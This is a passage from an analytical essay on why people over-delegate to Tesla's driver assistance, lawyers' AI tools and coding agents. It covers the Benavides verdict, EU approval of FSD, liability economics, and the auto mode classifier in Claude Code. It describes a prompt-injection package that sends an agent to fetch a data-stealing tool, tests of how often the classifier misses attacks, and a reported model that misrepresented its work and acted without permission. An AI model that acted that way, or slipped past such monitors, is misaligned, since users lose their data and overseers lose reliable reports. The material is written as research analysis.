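Tesla's advertising similarly conflicts with its warnings. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to visit her family and run errands. On its support pages, Tesla warns that the system cannot replace an attentive driver. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that people with slow reactions or poor eyesight have the most to gain from a self-driving car and are the least able to supervise one.

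Safety statistics are perhaps the most persuasive kind of advertising, because they seem to give the failure rate directly. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, who questioned Tesla's crash comparisons, write that the company could have used a separate federal count of airbag crashes. In their letter, they also quote a former employee who labelled video from Tesla's cars and who said, "Definitely don't trust Elon on this." The senators worry that inflated figures encourage drivers to rely too much on Full Self-Driving (FSD).

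Even a correct figure could have that effect, because Tesla's numbers measure the software and a supervising human together. Suppose ordinary drivers have seven crashes over some distance and drivers using FSD have one. If the people supervising FSD prevent nine in ten of the crashes it would otherwise cause, the software alone would have ten. "Seven times safer" would be true of supervised FSD, but a driver who stopped watching because of that claim would crash more often than an ordinary driver.

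None of this shows how many Tesla drivers look away because of what Tesla or Musk told them. The Volvo drivers became distracted while using a system called Pilot Assist, and the Ford driver in San Antonio was using BlueCruise. Neither name describes a car that can drive itself.

### Cars that are slow to object

In March 2024 IIHS began to rate how well carmakers' systems guard against driver inattention. Of the first 14, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. None earned the top rating, "good". The Tesla cars had software from before the December 2023 recall.

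IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests in which engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free cars, held a foam block about the size of a phone. To pass the reminder test, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and add a third or start slowing down within 20. The best system, Lexus's Teammate, gave its alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, the time a car at 60 mph takes to travel a quarter of a mile.

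Weak safeguards were therefore common across the industry, including among carmakers that gave their systems modest names. They also seem easier to fix than drivers' boredom. In each category, at least one system did well, and IIHS thought some of the others might need only a software update.

The ratings measure how cars respond to a distracted driver, so they don't show whether stricter cars make drivers more attentive. Super Cruise gives some reason to doubt that they do. It met all of IIHS's requirements for reminders and emergency procedures, and few people in the telephone survey took its name to mean they could let go of the wheel. Yet in IIHS's 2022 survey of owners, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, ahead of Autopilot users.

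The name can't explain this. One possible reason is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so they spend hours watching the car steer itself. Owners may also think that a car whose camera monitors them so closely will always alert them when they are needed. In that case, better monitoring would make people trust the car more and also force them to look at the road more often. Owners' reports of their trust don't show which effect is stronger, so the rating may still be a better guide to safety than the survey.

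### A new default for coding agents

A vendor can change a default setting more easily than it can change what people believe, since it can switch the setting for everyone overnight. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, replacing a default that asked the user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, an AI classifier screens the agent's actions and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return.

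The change formally grants agents more autonomy, but its practical effect depends on how the user behaved before. It removes a check for users who read every prompt, but adds one for those who approved them all by reflex or had a rule as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, because auto mode suspends such rules. People who had set a different default keep it unless they agree to switch, so the new default may have the least effect on the users who had most deliberately turned the checks off.

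Anthropic bases much of its safety case on the study in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and paid testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review every prompt as well would have added almost no protection. At those catch rates, an agent in auto mode could run nearly eight times as many commands as one supervised by the testers before it let through the same number of dangerous ones. Compared with a careful reader who catches 80%, it could run less than twice as many. The size of this margin matters because Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

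Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Some of the attacks in the test were ones Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the answers. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of how much auto mode misses in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

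A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the new default, because the models resisted nearly every attack with approvals off too, so auto mode could add little protection. The success rate with approvals off was 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts.

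The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his weblog that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. His example was a software package with instructions to download some "model files" before running its tests. The download tool is malicious and sends the user's data to the attacker. Every visible step looks routine, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch the attack.

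His preferred remedy is to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, such as in a well-isolated sandbox. Few people will set this up unless a vendor makes it the default.

Defaults give a vendor only limited control, since most Claude Code users had loosened the old default at some point. People keep a default when doing so is easy, but constant interruptions made this one hard to keep.

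It is especially hard to blame misleading marketing for the quarter of sessions that began with approvals off, because the command-line switch that turns them off has "dangerously" in its name. But Anthropic may be partly to blame for making the safer option so tedious.

Auto mode should help separate these explanations. If developers turned approvals off mainly because the prompts annoyed them, the share of sessions with no checks should fall well below a quarter now that auto mode offers a less annoying check. If the share hardly falls, and the remaining sessions are not in sandboxes, annoyance was not the main reason.

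## Does it matter who pays when the system fails?

A developer may know exactly how often an agent fails and still stop checking it if most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. A driver who texts creates one by putting pedestrians at risk. Moral hazard is the related tendency to take less care when another party, such as an insurer, has agreed to cover the loss and can't easily see how careful the insured person is.

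A check is worth making if q × d × L > s, meaning that it averts more expected loss than it costs. Suppose that the person deciding bears the whole cost of checking but only a share *a* of any loss. They have a selfish reason to check only if

a × q × d × L > s, or q × d × L > s / a

Someone who bears a fraction *a* of the loss will skip every check that averts less than 1/*a* times its cost. With half of the loss, they skip checks worth up to twice their cost, and with a tenth, up to ten times. We would therefore expect people to over-delegate more as their share of the loss falls.

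The same formula limits how much an externality can explain. If a driver bears half of the expected loss from a crash, and the expected loss he prevents by watching the road is 20 times the burden of watching, he has ample selfish reason to watch. If he looks at his phone anyway, there must be another cause.

The person who skips a check may also not get the full benefit of the time saved. If a developer gets only a share *b* of that benefit and the employer gets the rest, the developer skips checks that prevent losses worth less than *b*/*a* times the value of the time they take. A salaried developer who would go home no earlier, but could lose their job over a deleted database, may have a *b* smaller than *a*. They would then keep some checks that are not worth making. Doctors who fear malpractice suits might under-delegate for the same reason.

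### Who saves the time and who bears the loss

| Who drops the check | Who gains | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Driver using Level 2 assistance | The driver | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Lawyer | The lawyer, or a client who pays by the hour | The client, the opponent and the court, plus the lawyer if caught |
| Employed developer | The developer and the employer | Mostly the employer and its customers |
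| Founder or hobbyist using a coding agent | The founder or hobbyist | The same person, plus any customers |
| Vendor that leaves safeguards weak | The vendor, through sales | Users and bystanders, plus the vendor if a court finds it liable |

Among lawyers, the gain from saving time depends on how the client pays. American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they benefit from each hour they save, while defence lawyers usually bill by the hour. Plaintiffs' lawyers outnumber defence lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample of fake-citation cases. This fits the prediction, but there may be other reasons, such as differences in firm size.

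A lawyer's share of the loss also depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, looking up a citation was worthwhile if a fake one did more than about $1,200 of damage. But if only 6% of fakes lead to a court decision, a purely selfish lawyer would look it up only if getting caught cost them more than about $20,000 in penalties and lost business.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-documented dispute over who should pay for over-delegation began on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in the case, summarised the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

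George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from home. Autopilot limited its speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

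McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

The driver testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. These statements are compatible, since a person can know a rule and still think that breaking it is fairly safe. The two sides disputed what he had really expected.

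In the three months the driver had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and went back to using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

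Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had felt "my car's got it" when he dropped his phone. She conceded that he might have reached for the phone in an ordinary car too. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom threw out two claims before the trial but let the jury consider whether Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and given inadequate warnings. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it, writing that the evidence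 "more than supports" the jury's decision.

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Sixty-seven percent of $129 million is about $86 million, and few drivers have assets or insurance close to that. So even when a jury puts most of the blame on the driver, the victims may bear much of the loss unless someone richer also has to pay.

### Would making Tesla pay reduce careless driving?

Tesla has appealed, and says that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Its allies argue that such verdicts will make cars more dangerous. The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies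 that none of this was standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused other crashes. The Chamber argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding more, which it calls an "innovation tax", and that a carmaker might therefore face the least legal risk if it offered none.

The plaintiffs' case depended on the idea that Autopilot made drivers less careful. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, objects that this reasoning could apply to seatbelts and airbags, which might also make some people drive less cautiously. But Autopilot's safety, unlike a seatbelt's, depended on the driver's attention, which Autopilot was apparently reducing.

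Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* argues the opposite, that damages finally impose a cost on Tesla, which has oversold its driver assistance for a decade.

Liability could change what drivers do, how carmakers design their systems and whether they sell them at all. But it gives drivers little reason to be less careful. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a Marquette University Law School blog post, points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing for his own injuries. A driver who expects Tesla to compensate him if he crashes while texting would usually be wrong, and compensation would not help him if he died.

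The effect on design is probably larger. Suppose a stricter lockout would cost Tesla $1 million in lost sales and prevent $5 million of harm. If the company pays for none of the harm, its only financial reason to add the lockout is its reputation. If it pays for a third, the lockout saves it about $1.7 million, which is more than it loses in sales.

The Chamber's warning about withdrawn products is partly justified, because pedestrians don't pay carmakers for the technology that saves them. A company might drop a feature that prevents ten crashes and contributes to one if it has to pay for the one and earns nothing from the ten. But buyers do pay for their own safety, and Tesla still sells driver assistance seven years after the crash.

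The objection is stronger against the punitive damages than against making Tesla pay for a third of the harm. The full award is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. If Tesla escaped paying in about five out of six comparable cases, an award of that size would make it pay for roughly its share of the harm overall. The court documents don't establish that Tesla escapes that often. Florida law also requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages, and doesn't set the amount by how often a company escapes paying.

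The two sides also disagree about how to apply Florida's usual cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. Tesla's supporters triple only its $43 million share, for a limit of about $128 million. Bloom tripled the whole $129 million, for a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters also cite a Florida appeals court's 2025 decision rejecting punitive damages against the company over another Autopilot crash.

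The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla too. A Florida state senator introduced a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there was no news of a ruling by early December.

### Do people check more when they must answer for the result?

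Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft what they did and didn't want AI to do in their work, and how responsible they felt for each task. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after a developer approved it. In 16%, it could decide and act with almost no human involvement.

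Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. The odds of being willing fell by 18% for each standard deviation increase in accountability, which would lower a 50% chance to about 45%. One developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

This supports the prediction less than it first appears to. Accountability did not significantly predict how much autonomy developers accepted overall, or whether they would let AI proceed without their approval. The second result matters more because giving up approval means giving up a check. The estimate was in the direction of less autonomy, but it was too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the 18%. Developers were more willing to give up approval on mentally demanding tasks, as one would expect if the effort of checking matters to them.

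The survey also measured people's feelings of responsibility and their preferences, not their share of the loss or their behaviour. Everything Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of work, explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues similarly found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. Developers answer for some tasks more than others, so if their share of the loss were the main influence, the same developer should grant much more autonomy on some tasks than on others.

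A few engineers do draw such distinctions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Claude Code users for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews another person's code for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto approves each action himself when he works on live infrastructure because, he said, "you're still responsible for what happens".

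Anthropic chose these users to promote auto mode, so they may be more thoughtful than most. Zhou takes more care when a mistake would affect his colleagues than when it would affect only his own code, which is the opposite of what a simple account of externalities predicts.

One explanation is that a bad review would hurt him too, since his colleagues would know whose agent had sent it. Another is that a bad review does more harm than bad code, because he can fix his own code before anyone uses it but can't unsend a review. He may also care about his colleagues. Any of these explanations would mean that people aren't always careless when the harm falls on someone else.

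People may be less careful when the victims are distant. Having to answer to a colleague may restrain them more than the risk of injuring a stranger. That would help explain why Wu and colleagues found less careful approvals among developers of safety-critical systems. But these developers may differ from the rest in many other ways.

### When somebody else agrees to pay

Insurance could reduce or increase over-delegation, depending on the policy. If an insurer covers all of a firm's losses from AI errors for a fixed premium, the firm has no financial reason to check the AI's work. If the firm must pay 20% of each loss, it has a financial reason to make only those checks that prevent losses of at least five times their cost. If the policy excludes AI errors, the firm bears the whole loss, although its customers may still suffer.

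An insurer can also demand precautions in return for cover. It can verify that a company keeps backups at another site or runs its agents in a sandbox, but it can't easily tell whether a developer reads approval prompts. Insurers could therefore best enforce precautions that don't depend on anyone's attention.

Insurers also have an interest in keeping liability low. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members make up nearly 63% of the American property and casualty insurance market, was among the groups that joined the Chamber in supporting Tesla.

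A carmaker could instead promise to pay for any crash while its system is driving. This would give the company a strong reason to keep the system off roads it can't handle, but it would also remove much of the driver's financial reason to watch. The promise therefore makes sense only for a car that doesn't need supervision. Level 2 systems depend on the driver's supervision for safety, and the promise could make drivers less attentive.

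### People who risk their own lives and data

Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as the Marquette blogger notes. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, but McGee also risked his own life by looking away from the road at 62 mph. Developers who lost their own databases bore most of the damage themselves, and most people in Charlotin's database of fake citations were representing themselves in court.

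These people over-delegated even though they bore much of the loss themselves, so the main reason can't be that someone else would bear it. A mistaken belief about the risk is often a better explanation. In Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), a lawyer recalls warning owners to stay alert and usually hearing that "the vehicle doesn't need me at all". Someone who says this thinks the car is safe for everybody, including himself. Inattention explains other cases, since a person who has stopped noticing a prompt isn't weighing anyone's losses.

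The effects of these causes can also multiply. A developer who bears a quarter of the loss skips checks worth up to four times their cost. If the developer also thinks failures are five times rarer than they are, the limit rises to 20 times. Correcting either problem alone would help, but the developer would still skip some worthwhile checks.

Being able to shift the consequences of failure onto others explains vendors' behaviour better than users'. McGee had one car and three months of experience, while Tesla had data from its whole fleet and a record of his 23 lockouts, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why it let him restart Autopilot each time. Bloom wrote before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". Tesla's supporters reply that it studied driver engagement and kept improving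 its warnings, so the company may have misjudged how well they worked. But it had better information than any of its customers and bore less of the physical risk.

We can still mostly only guess whether individual users would be more careful if they had to pay for the system's mistakes. Researchers could test this by repeating Anthropic's planted-command experiment and giving every tester a $50 bonus, which a randomly chosen half would lose if they approved the dangerous command. If that half still caught only about 14% of the commands, the risk of losing money evidently does little to keep people attentive. If they caught most of them, many of the original testers could probably have spotted the danger but had no reason to look.

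## Are institutions more cautious than individuals?

Someone who expects human caution to limit AI's autonomy could accept that drivers, lawyers and developers are often careless, but think this matters little because institutions make the highest-stakes decisions about delegation. A regulator may decide whether a carmaker can sell a system, and an employer can decide whether an agent may access customers' records.

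### Why an institution might take more care, or less

Institutions usually bear more of the loss than their employees do, so they have reason to require checks that an employee would skip.

Institutions also see more failures than individuals do. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000 changes, most developers will see none in their first 500 changes, but an employer with 200 developers who have each made that many should expect to hear of about 100 mistakes, provided the developers report them.

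An employer can also require separation of duties, meaning that the person who wants something done can't be the one who approves it. The approver doesn't share that person's deadline. If two people each catch 80% of mistakes independently, together they catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, so that each catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is less than one careful person would catch. Two lawyers suing Avianca, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, did very little checking between them before submitting a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

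Boredom is less of a problem for a committee that reviews a system once, before anyone uses it, than for a user who must approve 100 actions a day. A slow decision also gives the committee time to learn about other people's failures. But if the system was safe enough from the start, the committee under-delegates while it waits.

Other features of institutions weaken caution. A manager may earn a bonus for this year's output and move on before a failure occurs. Output targets measure finished work, so they don't capture the disasters that checks prevent. A firm that checks everything may also lose business to one that doesn't.

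### Europe's review of Tesla

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates afterwards. In the EU, an authority must approve a system before drivers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, after Americans had been using it for years.

The approval relies on an exemption. UN Regulation 171 sets rules for systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, and Jakobi says in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla's system does not fully comply. EU law allows exemptions for systems that are equally safe. Tesla argues in *Article 39*, a web page about its application, that many of the regulation's paragraphs prevent the software from taking safe actions it has learned from data.

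RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a review of more than 18 months, with over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The authority also compared test cars using the software in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it. This is fairer than comparing new Teslas with the whole American fleet, as Tesla has done. But the people in the test cars may have watched the road more closely than owners will after a year of uneventful trips. In April RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance, but by June it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe".

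RDW now requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of annually. RDW has said that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the software drove about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) without any "relevant incidents". That is too short a distance to estimate the rate of fatal crashes well. A system that averaged one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have an 86% chance of driving that far without one.

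Other EU countries may accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests, and Slovenia did so, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* explains. By early December, twelve countries had recognised it. A manufacturer can therefore start with the most willing authority and use its decision to persuade the others. Tesla was lobbying Swedish officials four days after the Dutch approval, before regulators had reviewed any documentation, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

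Approval across the EU is harder to get. It needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, and a rejection would also end the national approvals. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, which gave them leverage, because Tesla would have needed nearly every other country if both had refused. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) lists what Tesla changed under pressure from them and others. Besides renaming the system, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and reduced how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car, from 50% to 10%. Drivers must also now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, Jakobi reports. Germany and France now support approval, and the vote is due on December 15, 2026.

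The European process has restrained Tesla more than its customers' caution has. It delayed the system and changed how closely the car monitors the driver, which should reduce effective autonomy as well as granted autonomy.

Its weakness is that outsiders can hardly check it. Popa reported that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data (ETSC). RDW says that it verified Tesla's data and did not rely on them alone. ETSC also objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the countries vote behind closed doors, and that a yes vote would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. An exception for one company's product could then loosen the rules for everyone.

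Prior approval does not guarantee safety either. Ford's BlueCruise was engaged during the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and it has a European exemption of the same kind for hands-free motorway driving. The European version may differ from the American one, so we can't infer that European regulators approved the same flaws.

### Companies that held back

Anthropic gave individual subscribers a week's notice in August 2026 before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It kept auto mode opt-in at first for enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, so that administrators could review it. It planned to change their default within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email enterprise administrators before the change. Administrators can also set a default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode.

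Administrators do act as gatekeepers, but their caution may not have made agents safer. Where administrators waited, developers kept using the old approval prompts. If those developers read the prompts no better than Anthropic's paid testers did, the delay kept the weaker check in place.

Some companies set stricter limits of their own. Vorwerck reports that Nuro, a self-driving company, considered it too dangerous for security and legal reasons to let engineers skip permission checks. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a substitute in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers also use their settings to block the most dangerous commands. Gusto, a payroll company, routes its agents' connections to other software through a system that inspects and restricts them. These precautions work even if the engineer is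 bored. However, Anthropic chose these companies for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

OpenAI showed restraint with a model it had already built. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks later.

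OpenAI then went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

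OpenAI withheld a more capable model because it took autonomy that users had not granted, which is almost exactly what the willingness brake predicts. But an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have cancelled a model whose flaws customers were unlikely to notice. The delay was also short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

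### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

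The developers reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the volume grew so much, these percentages understate the rise in unreviewed pull requests and hide a rise in the number that reviewers commented on. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with roughly 99 of the 310. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they were doing more work than before but could not keep up with the new code.

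It isn't clear that this was over-delegation. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before reversing a change, so a company that reads less of its code might reverse fewer bad changes. But the lost human reviews might have caught little, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of what humans missed.

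Human review weakened before the company got the promised increase in output. Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement, while output took ten months to double. The target counted merged pull requests, not reviews, so managers could see output rise without seeing human review weaken. Late in the study, the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

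Other employers also press their staff to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Coinbase fired engineers who had not taken up AI tools, and Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well. An employee can use AI every day and still check its work, but these policies make it risky to hold back from using it.

Review is under strain elsewhere too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would expect cautious reviewers to do the reverse.

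### Nobody checked the references

Several layers of review can miss the same error. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would partially refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. An academic spotted the errors after publication, so both Deloitte and the department that paid for the report had missed them.

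Deloitte and the department each had a reputation to protect and enough staff to look up a reference. Deloitte's reviewers may have assumed that the writers had checked the sources, and the department may have thought it was paying Deloitte to check them. Sullivan & Cromwell and the Nevada County district attorney's office also produced false citations, though both had plenty of trained lawyers.

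### Tools the employer does not know about

An employer's rules have little effect on tools that staff use secretly. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken company policy in doing so, for example by putting confidential information into public chatbots. Two thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work.

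The policy violations are weaker evidence of over-delegation than they sound. Pasting a confidential document into a chatbot may leak the document, but it doesn't give the chatbot any power to act. Relying on output without evaluating it is closer to over-delegation, though some of that output was probably low-stakes, such as a personal message or a first draft. The survey also dates from around the end of 2024, before most companies had agents that could do much by themselves. Still, the survey does show that many employees will ignore an AI policy when it is inconvenient.

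A ban could make matters worse if staff move to personal accounts, where the employer can't restrict the agent or record what it does. Limiting employees' own access works better, because they can't give an agent access they don't have. If only two people in a firm can delete the production database, an unapproved agent used by anyone else can't delete it, unless someone has left a password where the agent can find it, as happened at PocketOS.

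### Does competition erode caution?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that institutions' caution will not last. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, firms and states that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that do not. Each transfer of control to AI may look sensible to the organisation that makes it, and humans could lose control overall even if no organisation wants that.

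Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change slowly and the market to punish badly controlled AI. These are separate claims. Slow change delays the adoption of AI, but it gives organisations no reason to keep checks on AI once they have adopted it.

Whether a careless firm suffers in the market depends on who bears the damage and how soon. A firm that can pass the damage on to outsiders already has a reason to drop useful checks, and competition adds to the pressure.

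Even a firm that bears the whole loss from a failure may be reckless for years without suffering one if failures are rare. Suppose that 100 firms each cut their costs by 5% by dropping a safety check, which leaves each with a 2% chance per year of a failure that ruins it. After three years, about 94 are still in business. A careful competitor has had higher costs throughout, and may have lost its customers before the difference in safety became visible. If the annual risk were 30%, only about 34 of the reckless firms would survive, and the careful one would look much wiser. Competition therefore rewards caution more when failures are frequent and visible to customers than when they are rare and disastrous.

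The recent cases support parts of both views. Intense competition among AI companies did not prevent OpenAI from pausing some of its work, though it may help explain why the pause was brief. The pause came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

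The company in He and colleagues' study partly fits the slow-change view. Despite generous AI budgets and a determined executive, adopting AI had no clear effect on output in its older code, whereas it raised output in newer code by about 44%. But human review declined quickly once output grew. Organisations seem able to drop a check much faster than they can reorganise around a new technology, especially when nobody has to announce the decision.

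### Which delegations pass through a gatekeeper

| Delegation | Who can stop it beforehand | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Selling driver assistance in the EU | Approval authorities and member states | How owners behave after months of use |
| Selling driver assistance in the US | The carmaker itself | Problems the regulator finds only after crashes |
| Looking away while the car drives | Only the car's driver monitoring | Short glances, phones held near the windscreen |
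| Filing an AI-written brief | A supervising lawyer, if there is one | Anything the opponent and the court also miss |
| Running a coding agent at a firm with central controls | The firm's administrators | Prompts approved unread, secret tools |
| Running an agent on one's own computer | Nobody, unless the vendor builds in limits | Nearly everything |
| Releasing a new AI model | The developer's own managers and safety staff | Flaws that their tests miss |

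A high-stakes decision does not always need a second person's approval. PocketOS held the bookings of many rental firms, but its founder could connect an agent to his systems without anyone's permission. Small organisations often have customers who depend on them but nobody other than the decision-maker who can refuse a risky step. The most consequential decision in the table, releasing a more capable model, is made largely by a company that profits from the release.

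Gatekeepers also have much more control over granted autonomy than over effective autonomy. A regulator can forbid a feature and an administrator can block a command, but neither can watch every user to check that they are still paying attention. Their caution is therefore most effective when they restrict what the system can do or make the product monitor its user, as European governments did with Tesla. If they approve a system on the condition that a person will supervise it, they are relying, like everyone else, on human attention, which tends to wander.

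## Do failures make people take autonomy back?

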